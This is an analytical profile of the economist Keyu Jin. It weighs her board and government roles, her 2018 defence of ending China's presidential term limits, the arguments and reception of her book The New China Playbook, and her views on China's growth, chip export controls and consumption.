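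The strength of that reason depends partly on how a company pays its directors. Richemont's share awards go to executives and employees, so its incentive plan gives Jin no direct stake in the share price. A single optimistic article about Chinese consumers would earn her little or nothing. She would more plausibly hesitate to offend a company or a government that could end her appointment. The seats also benefit her readers, since a director sees how businesses in China are doing long before the official statistics appear, although she can't reveal anything confidential.

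Listed companies announce board appointments and name their directors every year, so anyone can look up her seats there. Her government roles are the least well disclosed, with no comparable public record of her duties, pay or, in most cases, dates of service. Yet a paid post with Qatar or a committee seat at a Chinese regulator could affect what she feels free to say as much as a company directorship could.

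## How did she become a prominent commentator on China?

Jin was writing for the general public well before *The New China Playbook* made her widely known. In 2014 the World Economic Forum, which runs the annual Davos meeting of politicians and executives, named her a Young Global Leader. The programme selects people under about 40 from business, government, universities and other fields, and offers them courses, contact with one another and access to the Forum's events. Jin was then a lecturer read mostly by other economists, and the award probably helped her most by introducing her to executives, officials and conference organisers who could invite her to speak.

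Her columns reached people who would never attend such events. She found foreign readers through Project Syndicate, which distributes commentary to newspapers around the world, and Chinese readers through the business magazine Caixin. Other websites reprinted her work. One of them, China-US Focus, published by the China-United States Exchange Foundation, lists seven of her commentaries from 2015 to 2026. In the earliest, she argued that Chinese adults were too fixed on saving for consumption to surge, so real progress would have to wait for the next generation. She still makes versions of this argument. By 2019, the American investment magazine Barron's was calling her a "China whisperer".

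### The column on presidential term limits

In March 2018 China's legislature, the National People's Congress, abolished the limit of two five-year terms for the president, which allowed Xi Jinping to stay on after 2023. Many Western commentators saw this as a step towards dictatorship. Jin defended the change in a Project Syndicate column the following month:

- Long tenure is compatible with good government. Angela Merkel had just begun her fourth term as German chancellor, and most of Europe welcomed it.
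- Term limits can remove effective leaders and interrupt their policies. Xi needed time and authority to overcome groups that were blocking reform.
- Xi still faced checks. He had not chosen half of the Politburo Standing Committee, the top leadership body, and policy changes needed its consensus. Legislators could vote against him, and the government was unusually responsive to citizens on social media.

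Jin acknowledged that Deng Xiaoping, who led China's economic reforms, had introduced the term limits to prevent another period of brutal one-man rule. She thought the new leaders were too well educated and too aware of international norms to return to such rule, and wrote that removing the limits would not make Xi president for life.

Project Syndicate featured Jin with five other writers in a collection on the subject, *Good President/Bad Emperor?*. A commentary from the American research organisation RAND, *One Belt, One Road, One Ruler* (2018), described the change as a sign of "personalist rule", in which power belongs to one man more than to the party's institutions. The political scientist Minxin Pei warned that Xi's strongman tactics could backfire on him, according to Project Syndicate's *Minxin Pei on the Rise of Emperor Xi*. Both objected to the change without responding to Jin.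 Anonymous readers replied to her below a reprint of her column on the New Zealand website interest.co.nz. One called the column "pure CCP propaganda" but also made the serious argument that a government is not accountable to people who can never replace it.

That makes Jin's comparison with Merkel weak, because German voters or their parliament could have removed Merkel. Jin anticipated this objection and pointed to Xi's high approval ratings in international surveys. But approval is hard to measure where the state censors criticism, and a government that listens to complaints can stop doing so.

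Later events also weakened her case for ending term limits. In October 2022 Xi filled the Standing Committee with allies, and in March 2023 the legislature gave him a third term by 2,952 votes to none. Her main practical argument had been that reform needed a strong leader, and she had expected Xi to push reforms through. But in a 2025 interview with the American podcaster Lex Fridman, published as *Transcript for Keyu Jin*, she said that reform had slowed over the previous 15 years and that politics was probably the biggest barrier to good growth, though she was not discussing term limits at that point.

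### How did the book widen her audience?

The New York Times Magazine introduced Jin to general American readers with an interview, *Can the U.S. See the Truth About China?*, in March 2023, seven weeks before her book came out. Its opening presented her as trying to correct a deeply flawed Western understanding of China's economy and called the book "at times provocative and disquieting". The newspaper published another interview with her, *One View*, that September.

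Viking published *The New China Playbook* in the United States on 16 May 2023. The Financial Times chose it as one of its best summer books, according to the British publisher's page. Jin discussed it with David J. Lynch, the Washington Post's global economics correspondent, and with Kaiser Kuo, whose Sinica podcast has many listeners who follow China closely. That December she spoke about it at Princeton University. She has also written about chips, the trade war and China's property market for the New York Times, the Financial Times and the Guardian, according to her website.

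In July 2025 she presented the book to development economists at a World Bank conference in Washington. On 13 August Fridman released his conversation with her as episode *#477* (2025) of his podcast. His listeners are often more interested in technology than in economics. The two discussed her childhood, Confucianism, tariffs and AI as well as the book.

### What does the book argue?

Jin argues that China grew quickly without first adopting the institutions that Western economists often treat as conditions for growth, such as strong courts and secure property rights. Western observers tend to picture an economy that a few people in Beijing control. She describes one in which Beijing holds the political power but local governments make most of the economic decisions. She calls this the "mayor economy", though her "mayors" include provincial governors and party secretaries. In the World Bank's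 *A Book Talk with Keyu Jin* (2025), she explained how it works:

1. The central government sets a goal, such as faster growth or leadership in electric cars.
2. It can promote, demote or jail local officials, so they compete to meet the goal. For decades the main measure was growth in their area's output.
3. Local officials control land and permits and can influence bank lending. They use these powers to help promising private firms, which bring jobs, investment and tax revenue.
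4. The firms compete, and most eventually fail. By then the state should step back and let the market choose the winners.

Her main example was solar panels. In 2005, 13 Chinese cities began supporting the industry, and more than 100 eventually joined them. Over the period, the cost of solar power fell by about 90%, and the cities that supported the industry had the fastest growth in production and patents. This does not prove that the support caused the growth, because cities that already had engineers and suppliers may have been more likely both to support the industry and to succeed.

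Jin also qualified the claim, saying that subsidies for innovation helped but those for investment did not, and that many of China's attempts to catch up in established industries had failed. She told Fridman, for example, that China had made no progress with petrol engines. Her case for state support is therefore strongest for new industries in which no country has a lead.

The same incentives cause many of China's problems. When every mayor pursues the same goal, 80 cities end up with their own brands of electric car, which wastes capital and leaves too many factories. Officials also gain little from spending on pensions or health care, so households keep saving for emergencies and buy too little of what the factories make. Jin suggests judging officials on consumption as well as output. She points out that they neglected pollution until Beijing began to penalise them for it.

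The book also describes how Chinese families make economic decisions across generations. One of her examples is the "six wallets" that pay for a young couple's home: their own two and those of their four parents. This helps explain how people on modest incomes can buy homes in Beijing that cost about as much as homes in San Francisco.

She is less confident when she moves from families to politics. In The China Project's *Parsing out China's political economy* (2023), a transcript of the Sinica episode, Kuo said the book claims that Chinese culture suits China's system of government, and predicted objections. Jin replied that this was the right objection and that she had not studied the matter closely enough to be an authority on it. She added that values change between generations and that culture was not the main reason for China's high saving. After these answers, the political claim looks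 more like an impression than a finding, though the economic argument is unaffected.

### How did reviewers and critics respond?

Many reviewers liked the book. Denis Staunton, the Irish Times' China correspondent, wrote in *Three new perspectives on China's global ambitions* (2023) that there was "no better place to start" for understanding China today. Publishers Weekly called the book a "thoughtful debut", and Kirkus Reviews judged Jin well qualified to be a "cultural interpreter". The American publisher's page quotes the Asian Review of Books praising her for avoiding ideology.

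Staunton also quoted a passage from the book that is in some tension with Jin's 2018 column: "paternalism must give way to greater political representation for all". Jin doesn't say there that this means competitive elections, but the statement goes further than her earlier case for "hidden democratic processes".

Indermit Gill, the World Bank's chief economist, challenged her more directly when he hosted her talk. He called her a "super elite" and asked how she could know what life was like for a typical Chinese person. Jin answered that she spends much of her time visiting local areas and talking to entrepreneurs and officials. Her answer is reasonable for businesses and local government but weaker for ordinary workers.

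Gill then questioned her optimism about young consumers. He said household consumption had stayed at around 40% of China's output for ten years, compared with 60% in India. Jin replied that young people are still a small group with low incomes and poor job prospects, and that they will spend more as they grow older and richer. As evidence of their different attitudes, she said that people under 35 account for 85% of consumer credit.

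Her own research gives a reason to doubt this. As in her 2015 model of household credit, people under 35 may be borrowing heavily more because of their age than because of a new attitude to money, and they may save as their parents did once they reach 50. Testing her prediction would require comparing them with earlier generations at the same age. Jin said her data show them spending more than the previous generation on things like restaurants and clothes, but this does not establish a lasting fall in saving.

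They also disagreed about how far markets run the economy. Gill accepted that Chinese markets work well for goods but said the state still directs much of the land, labour and capital. As evidence, he cited the large number of empty homes and the amount of investment China needs for each extra unit of output, which is higher than it was in South Korea and Japan at a similar stage. Jin largely conceded the point, though she said the misuse of capital had declined over time.

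When Jin asked what would have happened without China's model, Gill suggested comparing China with South Korea, Taiwan and Hong Kong. Jin replied that "small city states" are poor comparisons for a country of 1.4 billion people. But South Korea has more than 50 million people and is not a city state. Its governments also supported chosen industries during its rapid growth. That supports Jin's view that the state can help, but not the idea that a country needs China's political system for the state to do so.

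### Is she too sympathetic to Beijing?

Some of the suspicion about Jin concerns her father, Jin Liqun. He was China's vice minister of finance from 1998 to 2003 and president of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank from January 2016 to January 2026. The bank has many member countries, but it is based in Beijing and China is its largest shareholder. He therefore held a prominent post that depended on the Chinese government's goodwill when she wrote the term-limits column, published the book and gave most of her best-known interviews.

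*A Burgeoning World Power, its Past, and its Potential Future*, a review in The Book Review India, mentions his posts and concludes that Jin has "loyalties and commitments both inside and outside China". But it also says she "worked in" China's banking regulator, the World Bank and the IMF, which seems to describe advisory and visiting roles as jobs.

Kuo asked Jin what she says to people who consider her too pro-Beijing, especially those who know who her father is. She did not mention him in her reply. She said critics in China call her too pro-Western, and that she is "not really pro anything". She also said she tries to "overcorrect a little bit" for Western media bias by focusing on what the West gets wrong, but that the book has room for a fuller account.

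By her own account, Jin chooses the points she believes her audience is missing, so a short television interview with her is a poor guide to what she thinks of China as a whole. Viewers who don't know this may mistake her selection for a balanced assessment.

She also asked why Americans worry about Chinese competition if the system is as bad as they claim. This is a good reply to people who predict China's collapse. But it doesn't answer those who object to the government's treatment of dissidents or minorities, because a government can build excellent industries and still mistreat people.

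Jin has publicly criticized China's economic policy. Five days before her book came out, the Wall Street Journal published her essay "China's Economy Is Leaving Behind Its Educated Young People". At the World Bank, she said that official figures probably understate youth unemployment, and that China had produced about 100 million graduates in roughly 15 years, many without the practical skills employers want. Factories will need to fill 30 million jobs that few graduates want. She also complained that policymakers had ignored demand, and that officials who once won promotion by taking risks now avoid them.

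She is gentler about China's leader, Xi Jinping, whom she described in the same talk as "someone who really knows the grassroots". She said the government had gone "a little astray" a few years earlier but had since returned its attention to the economy. Her criticism is mostly about policies and officials' incentives, and much less about who holds power. An economist might well choose those subjects anyway, but someone who wanted to keep good relations with Beijing probably would too.

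Jin has described the risks rich people face if they speak out in China. Discussing Jack Ma, the founder of the online retailer Alibaba, with Fridman, she said that billionaires there can prosper if they keep their heads down, work with the government and are not "too outspoken", though she said she was not judging whether this was right. She also argued that there were good regulatory reasons for halting the 2020 share sale of Ma's financial company, which operated like a bank without being regulated as one. But she also said at the World Bank that Chinese social media has vibrant debate about many important issues. Neither remark about speaking out concerned her own freedom to do so, and both can be true if the authorities tolerate complaints about daily life more readily than challenges from powerful people.

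### What has she said about China's growth and AI?

Jin has sometimes been too optimistic about growth. In her September 2023 interview with the New York Times, which Wenxuecity reposted in Chinese, she said that China would become the world's largest economy in about ten years if it grew 1.5 percentage points faster than the United States each year. But China's output was then only about 65% of America's at market exchange rates. After ten years at that pace, it would reach:

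65% × 1.015¹⁰ ≈ 75%

China would take nearly 30 years to catch up. The extra growth alone would not be enough, though a stronger yuan could shorten the time. After adjusting for its lower prices, China's economy was already the larger one.

By 2025 she was warning that China could face a decade or more of very low growth if it mishandled the collapse of its property market. The collapse had damaged local government budgets and the financial system, which both relied on property. She was much more confident about technology. She told Fridman that the United States would lead for some time in "zero to one" breakthroughs, or completely new technologies, but that China was better at making them cheaply and spreading them through the economy. Her examples from AI were DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose low-cost models surprised the industry in early 2025, and "AI Plus", a government programme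 to bring AI into as many sectors as possible.

Jin also argued that American restrictions on chip exports had backfired by giving Chinese companies a reason to develop their own chips, which they had little reason to do while they could buy the best foreign ones. This is plausible, but DeepSeek's success is only limited evidence for it. The restrictions may have both encouraged Chinese chipmakers and slowed Chinese AI companies, and nobody knows what DeepSeek would have built with unlimited access to American chips. Jin dismissed the question of who will win the AI race as "old thinking", because countries depend on one another for essential parts and materials.

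These remarks are about AI's economic and competitive effects. So are her references to AI at the World Bank and in her April 2026 commentary, neither of which covers AI safety in the sense of preventing powerful systems from causing serious harm. She came closer to the subject in 2023, when she told Kuo that AI "can actually manipulate our preferences". But she called the remark a digression, and her point was that economists usually treat preferences as fixed. Her comments to Fridman on regulation were also more general. She said China lets companies innovate first and regulates them afterwards, and the results in finance had sometimes been "disastrous".

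In the April 2026 commentary, which interest.co.nz reprinted as *Keyu Jin assesses China's 15th Five-Year Plan*, she argues that China's growth keeps slowing despite breakthroughs in AI, electric vehicles and advanced manufacturing because these industries are too small to replace property. High-end manufacturing made up only about 6% of output in 2025 and brings local governments relatively little revenue. She argues that only consumption is large enough to sustain growth, and that the government's plan for 2026–30 is the first to give it priority. She adds that stronger demand at home would make China less vulnerable to foreign pressure.

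Her most specific example is rural pensions. She writes that they average about $35 a month and will rise to about $140 within five years, and cites estimates that this change alone could eventually raise consumption by 5 to 10 percentage points of output. The direct effect would be much smaller. If about 180 million people each received an extra $105 a month and spent all of it, the total would be:

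$105 × 12 × 180 million ≈ $227 billion a year

That is about 1.2% of China's output. Reaching even the lower estimate would also require working-age families to save much less because they no longer had to support their parents or worry so much about their own old age. Jin herself writes that the plan will take time to produce results, and that it "remains to be seen" whether consumption will rise much in the near term.
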